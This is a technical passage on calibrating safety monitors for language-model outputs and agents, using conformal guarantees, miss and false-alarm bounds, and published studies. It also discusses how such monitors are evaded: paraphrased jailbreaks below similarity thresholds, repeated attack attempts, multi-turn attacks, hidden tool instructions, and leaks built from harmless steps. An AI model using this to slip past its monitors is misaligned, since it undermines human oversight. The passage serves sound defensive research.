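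Allowing for even the more favourable of these figures would make a monitor much less selective. The calculation uses angles because cosine distances can't simply be added. The radius of 0.26 in the earlier worked example includes everything within about 42° of a known harm. A similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26°, which would extend the alert zone to 68°, a cosine distance of 0.63. A similarity of 0.62 corresponds to 52°, which would extend the zone to 94°. Unrelated texts in the summarization study had similarities near zero, or angles near 90°, so a monitor with the 94° radius would alert on nearly everything.

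These are also typical paraphrases, whereas Δ has to cover the worst one. Measuring more paraphrases doesn't solve this, because nobody can list all the ways to phrase a request. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) instead declares a finite list of edits for each text. If every meaning-preserving edit on the list moves the embedding less than every meaning-changing edit does, a radius can separate the two groups. The certificate is exact for the listed edits but doesn't cover any others.

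An operator can get a weaker guarantee by adding paraphrases to the calibration data. If a fixed program rewrites each harmful calibration example once, the ordinary bound covers future harmful examples that the same program has rewritten. It doesn't cover a person who tries many versions and sends the one that gets past the monitor.

### What remains against deliberate evasion

The bound on misses applies to harmful messages drawn at random from some distribution, not to messages chosen to avoid the monitor. If any harmful message lies outside the alert zone, someone who finds it can send it every time, and the miss rate for that person is 100%. To rule this out, the zone would have to contain every possible harmful message, including those that look almost exactly like harmless ones.

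Evasion may still be difficult in practice. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrased jailbreaks against a defence that combines similarity search with other checks, and found that 16.1% of prompts fell below the similarity threshold and 1.4% succeeded against the full system. But these rates were observed on one set of attempts and are not a guarantee, since a more determined person could succeed more often.

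Of the methods above, only two keep a proven bound against someone who knows how the monitor works. The enlarged radius does so for changes of limited size. Adaptive conformal inference does so for any harms, as long as the operator learns about every miss, but it can cause an extreme number of false alarms. If every attack lies beyond any radius the calibration examples can supply, the monitor catches an attack only while it is alerting on everything. With a 10% target, the rule eventually misses one attack in ten and alerts on everything when the other nine arrive. The miss rate matches the target exactly, but nearly all harmless traffic during those periods raises an alarm.

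## What can be guaranteed for a monitor of model outputs?

A language model writes its response piece by piece, and an operator usually wants to stop a harmful response before it is finished, so the monitor has to check each response many times. The operator can still guarantee a maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate by calibrating the monitor on whole responses instead of single checks.

### One score for each response

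Suppose a threshold flags 1% of harmless sentences. If the checks were independent, the monitor would raise a false alarm on 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%, of harmless responses with 40 sentences. Sentences in one response are related, so the real figure could be anywhere from 1% to 40%. A single alert is enough to interrupt the user, so *SentGuard* (2026), which checks responses sentence by sentence, counts a safe response as a false positive if the guard flags it at any point.

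The solution is to reduce each response to its most suspicious score, which for a distance-based monitor is the smallest distance to known harm at any check. If four checks give distances of 0.62, 0.41, 0.28 and 0.55, the monitor flags the response if and only if the threshold r is at least 0.28. The rank argument then applies to this one number per response. The responses must be exchangeable with each other, but they can differ in length, and the sentences within one can depend on each other in any way. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) proves a high-confidence guarantee of this kind for any rule that scores a sequence step by step, including distance-based rules.

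An alert that arrives after the harm appears is of little use, so to bound misses, the operator should take the smallest distance up to the first harmful sentence and ignore later checks. The drone monitor used only the distance at the moment of failure. Including earlier checks never raises a calibration distance, so it cannot increase the radius or the rate of false alarms.

### Conformal risk control

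The general rule for setting the threshold is conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). It starts from a loss, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly the monitor did on one response. For false alarms, the loss on a harmless response is 1 if the monitor flags it and 0 if it doesn't. With n harmless calibration responses, the operator chooses the most sensitive threshold, here the largest radius, for which

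(n/(n + 1)) × (average loss on the calibration responses) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

For misses, the loss on a harmful response is 1 if no alert comes in time. The operator chooses the smallest radius that satisfies the same inequality, with harmful responses replacing harmless ones and ε replacing α.

With 99 harmless responses and α = 5%, the left side is (number flagged + 1)/100, so the monitor may flag at most four of them. When every loss is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary conformal threshold in different notation.

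The term 1/(n + 1) comes from assuming that the monitor gets the new response wrong, with the maximum loss of 1. A second operator who knew the new response's actual loss at every threshold could use that loss instead to keep the average over all n + 1 responses within α. Because the actual loss is at most 1, this operator would never need a more cautious threshold than the first. The second operator's threshold also doesn't depend on which response is new, so by exchangeability the expected loss on the new response equals the expected average over all n + 1, which is at most α. The first operator's threshold is at least as cautious, so its expected loss is at most α too.

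The last step works only if a more cautious threshold never increases the loss on any response. The paper shows that without this condition, the expected loss can be close to 1 whatever the target. An operator therefore can't use the rule directly to limit a combined loss from misses and false alarms, because a larger radius reduces misses but increases false alarms.

The rule goes beyond ordinary conformal prediction when the loss can be a fraction, such as the share of a response's harmful sentences that the user sees before the alert. With 99 harmful responses and a 10% target, the losses can total at most 9, which allows nine complete misses or eighteen responses in which the user sees half of the harmful sentences. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues used a fractional loss to limit the share of each gut polyp that an image model failed to mark. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10%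 target, the average missed share was 9.87%.

This rule gives the average guarantee. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the stronger guarantee, about a single monitor, by replacing the average loss with an upper confidence bound on it. When every loss is 0 or 1, the paper recommends the exact binomial bound, which gives the high-confidence sample sizes worked out earlier. The choice of bound matters when examples are few. With 99 harmless responses and a 5% limit at 95% confidence, the monitor can flag one calibration response under the exact bound but none under the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, a looser formula that also handles fractional losses.

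### Thresholds compared with sequential tests

Schirmer and colleagues tested both kinds of threshold, using the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound for the high-confidence one. A verifier, a model that judges another model's output, scored how safe the text looked so far, and the monitor raised an alarm the first time the score fell below a fixed threshold. Distance to the nearest known harmful example is also low when text looks harmful, so it could replace the verifier's score without changing the rest of the method.

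| Data | What counted as unsafe | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems answered by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B | A wrong answer | A model trained to grade steps of reasoning |
| FineHarm, a set of single exchanges | Harmful text | A small model trained on FineHarm to detect harm token by token |
| Anthropic's red-team conversations | A successful attack | Llama Guard, a general guard model |

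They compared the thresholds with two versions of e-valuator, the method of Sadhuka and colleagues, which accumulates evidence from step to step. At each step it estimates the ratio

(probability of the scores so far in a failed run) / (probability of the scores so far in a successful run).

If the ratios are exact, they form a test martingale in a successful run, so an alarm set at a ratio of 20 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever going off. But e-valuator has to estimate the ratios with a classifier for each step, and estimation errors can push the chance above this limit. To account for these errors, the second version records the highest ratio in each held-out successful run and sets the threshold from those values.

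Schirmer and colleagues set most of their monitors to limit false alarms. Both thresholds and the second version of e-valuator stayed within the limit on all the data. The first version of e-valuator exceeded limits of 5% and 10% for Mistral-7B.

Detection depended mostly on the verifier. The monitors caught nearly all harmful responses on FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained for the task, but fewer than 80% on the red-team conversations, where the verifier was Llama Guard. On the mathematics problems, replacing the verifier with Mistral-7B's own confidence in the words it was writing, which takes less compute, cut detection from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm limit near 30%.

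The two papers disagree about which method is faster. Sadhuka and colleagues found that e-valuator usually raised the alarm earlier than a calibrated threshold on the verifier's score. On mathematics problems with a 30% false-alarm limit, e-valuator took 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. Schirmer and colleagues found that their thresholds flagged wrong answers about halfway through, much earlier than e-valuator did.

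The papers may disagree partly because Schirmer and colleagues averaged delay only over the responses a monitor caught. Suppose one monitor catches 50 of 100 harmful responses, all at step 2. A second catches the same 50 at step 2 and the remaining 50 at step 8. The second monitor is clearly better, but its average delay is 5 steps instead of 2. The papers also used different models and verifiers, so neither result shows which method is faster in general.

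Schirmer and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that limited misses instead, which is more relevant to a harm monitor. The miss rate stayed at the chosen level, but false alarms were frequent when that level was low. They tested this only on mathematics problems, so the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms a bound on missed harmful text would cause.

They also say that e-valuator can't limit misses, but Sadhuka and colleagues say it can if the user swaps the roles of successful and failed runs. The swap does give a bound on misses, but the test then gathers evidence that a run is going well, so it can clear a good run early but can't stop a bad one early.

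### Attacks spread over a conversation

Conf-Guard, the conversation monitor from Zhang and colleagues, limits misses on harmful outputs. It scores each turn of a conversation and halts the conversation when the score is at or below a threshold. In its main version, it checks each response before the user sees it. The theorem guarantees that, if a new malicious conversation is exchangeable with the calibration conversations, then with probability at least γ the monitor halts it before the user sees any jailbroken response. The attack success rate is therefore at most 1 − γ on average.

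Calibration uses malicious conversations in which the first jailbroken response is labeled. The lowest score up to and including that response determines which thresholds would have halted the conversation in time, so calibration again uses one number per sequence. The turns needn't be exchangeable, so an attacker can change tactics during the conversation. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiring red teams at random from a fixed pool, which would make the conversations exchangeable.

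The bound counts every malicious conversation, including those in which the model refuses to help. If a model refuses 60% of attacks, it meets a 50% limit on attack success without a monitor. To meet a 10% limit, the monitor has to stop three quarters of the remaining attacks. An operator who wants a bound on missed harmful responses should calibrate only on conversations that contain a harmful response.

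The bound also applies to each conversation separately. If attacks succeed 5% of the time and an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Zhang and colleagues scored each new turn by an existing classifier's probability of a jailbreak and by the average Euclidean distance from the turn's embedding to the five nearest turns in a set of harmless conversations. They tried each score alone and the sum of the two. They also tried halting when either score crossed its own threshold, and halting only when both did. For a 90% guarantee, the last rule requires calibrating each score to 95%, because an attack gets through if either score misses it.

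They tested these rules on six data sets. In four, a language model attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5, using 13 strategies on ten topics. The other two contained Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses to attack prompts written by people, along with harmless conversations from real users. Each target model ran once with its normal behaviour and once with instructions to comply more readily. Three people checked a sample of the automatic labels and agreed with 95.5% of them on average.

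Zhang and colleagues found no violation of the guarantee across 78 combinations of data set, classifier and setting. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when the monitor halted 5% of harmless conversations.

| Attacks | Target model's behaviour | Best single classifier | Conf-Guard | Distance to harmless turns alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Normal | 31.4% | 19.8% | Not reported |
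| Written by people | Compliant | 56.2% | 47.2% | Not reported |
| Automated, on Gemini | Normal | 9.6% | 10.1% | 32.2% |
| Automated, on Gemini | Compliant | 13.0% | 12.5% | 30.8% |
| Automated, on GPT | Normal | 5.8% | 3.8% | 11.5% |
| Automated, on GPT | Compliant | 3.8% | 3.4% | 9.6% |

These success rates were measured by trying many values of γ and reading off the results at 5% false refusals. They are not guaranteed, since an operator has to fix γ in advance. At the γ that gave 5% false refusals, the monitor was guaranteed to stop 44.5% of attacks in the hardest case, human-written attacks on the compliant model.

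The last column has the closest evidence here on embedding distances. Distance alone did better than several of the classifiers on the automated GPT attacks. It did much worse on human-written attacks in a version of the test that judged prompts before the model answered. In that version, with 5% false refusals, it failed to halt 73% to 77% of the malicious conversations at the first malicious prompt. This may be because real users' harmless conversations are more varied, so an attack stands out less.

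The guarantee held with as few as 15 calibration conversations, although results varied more from one small set to another. Finally, Zhang and colleagues calibrated on ten attack strategies and tested on the other three. The miss rate stayed within the bound in most cases but not all, as expected when exchangeability fails.

### What carries over to distance from known harm

None of these studies calibrated the distance to known harmful examples. Schirmer and colleagues used classifier probabilities and a model's confidence in its own words, and the only distances in Conf-Guard are to harmless text. The guarantees still apply to the distance to harmful examples because they hold for any fixed score, but detection rates, false-alarm rates and delays depend on the score, so an operator has to measure them for the embedding in question.

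The guarantees also hold only if new responses resemble the calibration responses. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), thresholds that flagged under 2% of legitimate calibration responses flagged 15 of 192 new legitimate responses (8%) from one model and 69 of 192 (36%) from another.

The designer of a distance-based monitor must also decide how much text to embed at each check, an issue that a classifier trained on partial responses may already handle. If the monitor embeds the whole response so far, one harmful sentence after a long harmless introduction may barely move the vector. If it embeds only the latest sentence, it may lose the context that makes the sentence harmful. Any fixed choice keeps the guarantee, but a poor one causes more false alarms.

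### A worked specification

Suppose an operator wants to be 95% confident that an embedding-similarity monitor catches at least 95% of a chatbot's harmful responses. The numbers below are invented.

1. **Population.** The operator hires testers at random from a large pool. Each works alone and tries to get harmful responses from the current version of the model, with no monitor interrupting. Reviewers apply a written policy and mark the first harmful sentence in each harmful response. In all, 324 testers obtain at least one. These examples stand for what testers from this pool can get from this model, not for harmful responses in ordinary use, which the operator would have to sample from real traffic.
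2. **Split.** The operator randomly assigns 200 of the successful testers to the reference set and 124 to the calibration set. The reference set stores the harmful passages from all the responses of its 200 testers. The calibration set takes one harmful response at random from each of its 124.
3. **Score.** After each sentence, and before the user sees it, the monitor embeds the latest three sentences and measures the cosine distance to the nearest stored passage. The operator settles on the embedding and the three-sentence window using only the reference examples and harmless text.
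4. **Threshold.** For each calibration response, the operator records the smallest distance up to and including the first harmful sentence. With 124 responses, the exact binomial bound allows two misses, so r is the third-largest of these distances. If the largest three are 0.57, 0.49 and 0.44, r is 0.44.
5. **False alarms.** The operator runs the finished monitor on 3,000 harmless responses from ordinary traffic, each from a different user, and it flags 66 of them, or 2.2%. The 95% upper confidence limit is 2.7%. If that is too high, the operator needs a better score, because reducing r would break the bound on misses.

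The operator may then claim:

> We are 95% confident that this monitor raises an alert by the first harmful sentence for at least 95% of the harmful responses that testers from this pool get from this version of the model. The detection rate counts each tester equally and uses our reviewers' definition of harm.

The operator can add, also with 95% confidence, that at most 2.7% of harmless responses in similar traffic raise an alert. The confidence that both statements are true is then only 90%.

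If an average guarantee is enough, the same 124 responses allow five misses instead of two, so the radius becomes the sixth-largest distance. This will usually cause fewer false alarms. But the operator could then claim only that monitors calibrated this way catch at least 95% of such responses on average.

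## What changes when the monitor watches an agent step by step?

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, calling software tools and sending messages. A monitor can check the agent before every action. But each action affects what happens next, so the steps of one run are too closely related to serve as separate calibration examples. A long task also gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm.

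### One example from each run

Suppose a monitor embeds a coding agent's transcript after every step. The transcript at step 40 contains everything in the transcript at step 39, so anyone could put a run's shuffled transcripts back in order. The transcripts are therefore not exchangeable. Ten harmful 50-step runs produce 500 transcripts in total but only ten independent examples of harm.

The drone monitor avoided this problem by storing only the first unsafe state from each run, so the bound on misses applied to whole runs. An operator can do the same for an agent, as long as its runs are independent.

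Restarting the agent doesn't necessarily make a run independent of earlier ones, because attempts at the same task on the same website are likely to fail in similar ways. In a test of browser agents, Gao therefore counted all runs built from one task template as a single unit.

### Finding the first harmful step

The drone's observer could stop a flight when it became unsafe. It is harder to choose when to stop a language-model agent, because the effect of a step may depend on later ones. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) compare labeling a step by whether it achieved its own immediate goal, which a reviewer can often check, with labeling it by whether the run can still succeed afterwards, which nobody can observe directly. For harm, the corresponding labels would be based on whether an action is harmful in itself and whether harm is still avoidable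 after it.

The conformal guarantee works with either kind of label, as long as a rule picks one moment from each harmful run and reviewers apply the same rule to future runs. Picking an earlier moment leaves more time to react, but the agent's state may look more like an ordinary one. For an irreversible action, such as sending an email, the stored state should come from before the agent acts and include the proposed action.

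Sampling can help estimate whether a run is still likely to succeed. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) let an agent finish its task several times from each step and averaged the final rewards. They then used conformal prediction to label each step as a success or failure based on its average. Each step received two p-values, one from comparison with known successful steps and one from comparison with known failed steps.

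Suppose there are 99 calibration steps of each kind, and a new step has an average reward of 0.3. If four of the successful steps had a reward of 0.3 or lower, the first p-value is 5/100 = 5%. If 39 of the failed steps had a reward of 0.3 or higher, the second is 40/100 = 40%. With a limit of 10%, the step counts as a failure, because its reward is unusually low for a successful step but not unusually high for a failed one. When both p-values are above the limit, or both are below it, the step gets no label.

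This limits the chance of labelling a successful step as a failure, or a failed step as a success, to 10% each. The bound covers only the labels, and it requires a set of steps that someone has already sorted correctly. Kaur and colleagues used the labels to train probes on the activations of a Llama-2-7B agent, and the probes have no guarantee. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the reported accuracies ranged from 83% to 100% on familiar kinds of task and from 50% to 100% on unfamiliar ones. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, they ranged from 60% to 95%. Every ALFWorld figure is a multiple of 5%, so each may be based on only about 20 steps.

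### A fixed agent and enough history

The calibration runs have to come from the agent that the monitor will watch. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) notes that updating an agent shifts its scores, and recommends calibrating again on new runs. An update could be a new model, prompt, tool or permission. An agent that saves notes from past tasks may change even if nobody updates it. Alerts don't cause this problem within a run, because the agent behaves as it did during data collection until the first alert.

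Feldman and colleagues also assume that the drone's state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. A drone's position, orientation and velocity come close to meeting this assumption, but an agent's latest action does not. For example, whether deleting a folder is harmful may depend on whether the user asked for it earlier.

The miss guarantee doesn't depend on this assumption, but leaving out history causes false alarms. If the record omits the user's request, a permitted deletion and a forbidden one look identical, so the monitor can catch the forbidden deletion only by alerting on both.

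The flight-test monitor shows how a few earlier readings can help. Each simulated aircraft handled differently in ways the monitor couldn't observe directly, and one set of readings gave too little information about how the aircraft would respond. Feldman and colleagues therefore based each prediction on the three latest sets, taken 0.05 seconds apart.

For a given limit on misses, using distances between these predictions caused fewer false alarms than compressing the three sets of readings with principal component analysis. Only the score based directly on the predicted sideways acceleration did as well or better. That score used the exact definition of an unsafe flight, which an operator of a language-model agent will rarely have.

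### Harm made of harmless steps

Some harmful runs contain no action that is harmful by itself. Suppose an agent reads customer records to answer a question, saves a summary in a shared folder, and later gives a contractor access to the folder. Each action is routine, but together they leak the records. A reviewer who judges the actions one at a time will mark the run as safe. The leak then never enters the calibration set, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

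A reviewer who reads the whole run can mark the moment when the contractor gains access, which brings the leak under the guarantee. But if the monitor embeds only the latest action, the marked state looks like any other change to a folder's permissions, and a radius large enough to include it will also include a lot of ordinary work.

Accurate scores for each step don't solve the problem either. Lin and colleagues describe a two-step task that depends on a single coin toss. The first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, so a monitor that gives each step a 50% chance of success is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two scores gives the task a 25% chance of success, but it never succeeds. If both steps instead succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time, yet the scores are the same because they contain no information about how the steps' outcomes are related.

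One partial remedy is to add up the evidence over a run. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, give each step a risk score s between 0 and 1 and score the run as

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_T),

where T is the number of steps. Five steps with a score of 0.2 give 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, which is higher than the score of a run with one step at 0.6 and the rest at zero. But the formula also makes long runs look dangerous, since 50 steps at 0.05 give 0.92. It doesn't help with the leaked records if every step scores close to zero. To detect that leak, the monitor needs a record that connects the contractor's access with what the agent put in the folder.

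Checking only the agent's final answer can miss even more. Opoku and Banahene tested this with questions from SQuAD, a public reading-comprehension data set, after making the right passage harder to find. They wanted at most 8% of runs to fail without intervention. A threshold calibrated on final answers alone missed failures in 31.7% of runs, because an answer could look good even when the retrieved passage didn't support it. Checking the retrieval step as well reduced this to about 0.1% or less, but the system then intervened in about 70% of runs instead of 45%.

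### What counts as one alarm

False alarms build up over the steps of a task just as they do over the sentences of a response. For a 5% false-alarm rate at each step, with independent steps, Gao gives these figures:

| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

Without independence, the false alarm rate for ten steps could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Errors in real runs tend to cluster. When Lin and colleagues tested two models in ALFWorld, a step was more likely to succeed if all the earlier ones had. If false alarms cluster in the same way, the rate for ten steps will be below 40%, but we can't tell how far below from the rate per step.

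The operator should therefore calibrate on tasks, using the most suspicious score from each harmless task, as with whole responses. If the steps were independent, limiting false alarms to 5% of 20-step tasks would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per step.

The alarm unit is the portion of an agent's activity for which the operator counts one alarm. If any alert makes a person review the whole task, the unit is the task. If the system retries failed tasks, one unit may include several attempts. Gao's results show that the choice of unit can affect detection. With a single attempt as the unit, a monitor based on visible text caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at a setting meant for 5% false alarms. With a set of ten attempts as the unit, it caught 2 of 38, even though Gao had recalibrated the threshold for each unit.

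The operator can count alarms while the agent is in use, but not misses. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) makes this distinction for agents that predict a set of possible labels at each step. A run counts as an error if any of its sets leaves out the true label, and nobody can check this without the true labels. The operator can easily observe the share of runs that the system passes to a person, but this generally differs from the share with errors.

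### High rankings with few detections

Gao audited monitors in four settings, using learned probes rather than distances. The activation monitors used a language model's internal activations. The text monitors used features of the visible text and, in most settings, another model's forecasts. The joint monitors combined the inputs of the other two. Gao calibrated every threshold on harmless units, with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate would be at most 5% or 10%, so none of the monitors has a guaranteed miss rate.

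The audit also reports AUROC, another name for AUC, which measures how well a monitor ranks the items it should detect above the others. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch nothing at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose 10% of harmless items score above every harmful item, and the other 90% score below every harmful item. AUROC is then 0.90, but a threshold that allows only 5% false alarms lies above all the harmful items, so the monitor catches none of them.

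| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Caught at the 5% setting | False alarms at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting | False alarms at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, joint | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| LASR, joint | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, average activation | 0.92 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, last activation | 0.80 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
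| AgentDojo, joint | 0.80 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activation | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The first two tasks gave the best results. Models Under Pressure involved recognizing high-stakes requests, and LASR involved predicting, before a model began to answer, whether it would refuse. Adding activations to the text monitor raised detection at the 5% setting from 38% to 64% on Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% on LASR. Neither monitor reached the 80% detection rate that Gao required at both settings. Some LASR test requests had appeared in the training data, but on the 762 that hadn't, the joint monitor still caught 71% and 77% at the two settings.

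AgentDojo tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the output of a tool. The monitors read the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, the model running the agent, just after it received those instructions and before its next action. Each unit was ten attempts at the same case. The monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. The two figures are also not fully comparable, because the AUROC was for individual attempts and the detection rate was for sets of ten.

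At the 10% setting, the monitor that used only the last activation raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7%), and the text and joint monitors each did so in 15 (20.0%). Gao had calibrated on 100 harmless units, so a lack of data doesn't explain the excess. If the calibration and test cases had come from one distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.17%. The test cases used different tasks, and the threshold evidently didn't transfer to them. Gao got 38 unsafe cases, short of the planned minimum of 40, so the audit labels the evidence insufficient for its planned comparison.

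ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent harmless units, too few to set even a 10% threshold. Recording more steps from the same tasks wouldn't have helped. The test set alone contained 2,237 recorded moments before an action, but many came from the same runs and templates.

Gao also trained a LASR monitor to do well at low false-alarm rates. This lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it raised detection from 77.8% to 81.1% and reduced false alarms from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt for the 5% setting lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. Choosing a monitor by AUROC may mean rejecting the one that works best at the threshold the team uses, but training for that threshold doesn't always help.

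These detection rates don't predict how a distance-based monitor would perform, though it would need just as many independent units.

### Robot monitors calibrated on successful runs

Robotics researchers have more experience monitoring embedded states over whole runs. They calibrate most of their recent monitors on successful runs, because failures are varied and can be expensive to collect. Like any calibration on safe examples, this limits false alarms but not misses.

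*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, a monitor for robot arms. It scores how unusual the robot's camera images and movements are at each moment. The alarm threshold varies over the run because some parts of a task normally produce higher scores than others. The method uses some successful runs to find the average score at each moment, and others to set how far above that average the threshold sits. A new successful run that is exchangeable with the calibration runs stays below the threshold throughout with probability at least 1 − α.

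Xu and colleagues tested nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. The best FAIL-Detect score in each case had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. One of the nine scores was the distance from an image's embedding to the nearest of 64 cluster centres from training. It was the best score in none of the 16 simulated comparisons and only one of the 12 on real robots.

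The guarantee often failed on the real robots when conditions changed. The team crumpled the towel and added a blue spatula to the scene, or replaced the cleaning towel with one of a new colour. With thresholds calibrated on runs from the familiar conditions, most scores did worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but the operator has to collect those runs first.

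Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tried to distinguish unfamiliar situations from dangerous ones. Their system, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the situation looks unfamiliar and the robot is also uncertain what to do. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained one neural network to copy the outputs of another, randomly chosen network on embeddings from successful runs. The copy is poor on unfamiliar embeddings, so the two outputs are far apart. To measure uncertainty, they sampled many possible actions and measured how widely they spread. They summed each score over a short window so that one odd moment wouldn't set off an alarm.

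The team calibrated on 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones. The table shows averages over the five tasks, with false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%.

| Type of threshold | Covered by the guarantee | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average time of the alert, as a share of the maximum run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated separately at each moment | No | 92% | 35% | 30% |
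| Varies over time, calibrated on whole runs | Yes | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Constant, calibrated on whole runs | Yes | 59% | 13% | 45% |

FIPER's main results use the first threshold, with a balanced accuracy of 78%. False alarms build up as in the 5% example, because the limit applied to each moment rather than to the whole run. The other two thresholds also had false alarm rates above their targets. Many test runs had altered objects or starting positions, so they weren't exchangeable with the calibration runs. FIPER also trained and calibrated the unfamiliarity score on the same runs, which the theorem doesn't allow. Ten calibration runs can't support a limit below 1/11, or about 9%.

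Distance also performed poorly here. The score based on distance to the nearest cluster centre flagged 76% of successful runs because it responded to anything new, whether or not the robot could handle it.

Newer robot monitors still have these limits. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) caps false alarms per run but notes that the cap holds only approximately for unseen tasks. *ReAP* (2026) also treats each successful run as a single calibration item and claims no guarantee for a finite number of runs.

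### Whole runs under drift

Opoku and Banahene designed ToolChain-CRC for agents whose tools and tasks change. It applies conformal risk control to whole runs, using a threshold to either accept a run or intervene. If the runs are exchangeable, the method limits the share of all runs that fail and get accepted. This is different from limiting the miss rate, because if 2% of runs are harmful, a system that accepts everything meets a 2% limit while missing every harmful run.

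To allow for change, the method represents each run as a vector and gives more weight to calibration runs that lie close to the current ones. With high probability, the bound is then

share of runs that fail and get accepted ≤ α + L × W.

W is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the weighted calibration runs would have to move, on average, to match the current runs. If every run moves slightly, W stays small, whereas total variation distance could be 100%. L is the most that risk can change per unit of distance, and the operator has to assume a value for it. Opoku and Banahene estimate L from past data using a high percentile of the observed changes, so some observed changes exceed the estimate.

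In one test, the target was 8% and the estimated allowance for drift and sampling error was 67.5 percentage points. Only 0.3% of runs failed and were accepted, but the system intervened in 97.7% of all runs. The bound was far too loose to explain the low failure rate, and Opoku and Banahene present the allowance as a warning sign rather than a certificate.

Another experiment used an agent that retrieved SQuAD passages and sometimes used a counting tool. The agent followed fixed rules and did not use a language model to generate text. After the tasks became harder, calibrating on the final answer alone led to accepted failures in 35.5% of runs, and a fixed threshold for whole runs led to 22.9%. The full method reduced this to 5.5%, below the 8% target, but intervened in 86.4% of runs. Of the 13.6% it accepted, about 40% were failures.

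However, nearly all the interventions were justified. Retrieval failed in 91.4% of these tasks, and the method counts a run as failed if any step fails, so at most 8.6% of runs were good. Runs that were both good and accepted made up about 8.1% of the total, so the system intervened unnecessarily in at most 0.5% of runs. With so few good runs, the test is weak evidence of how often the method would interrupt an agent that usually succeeds.
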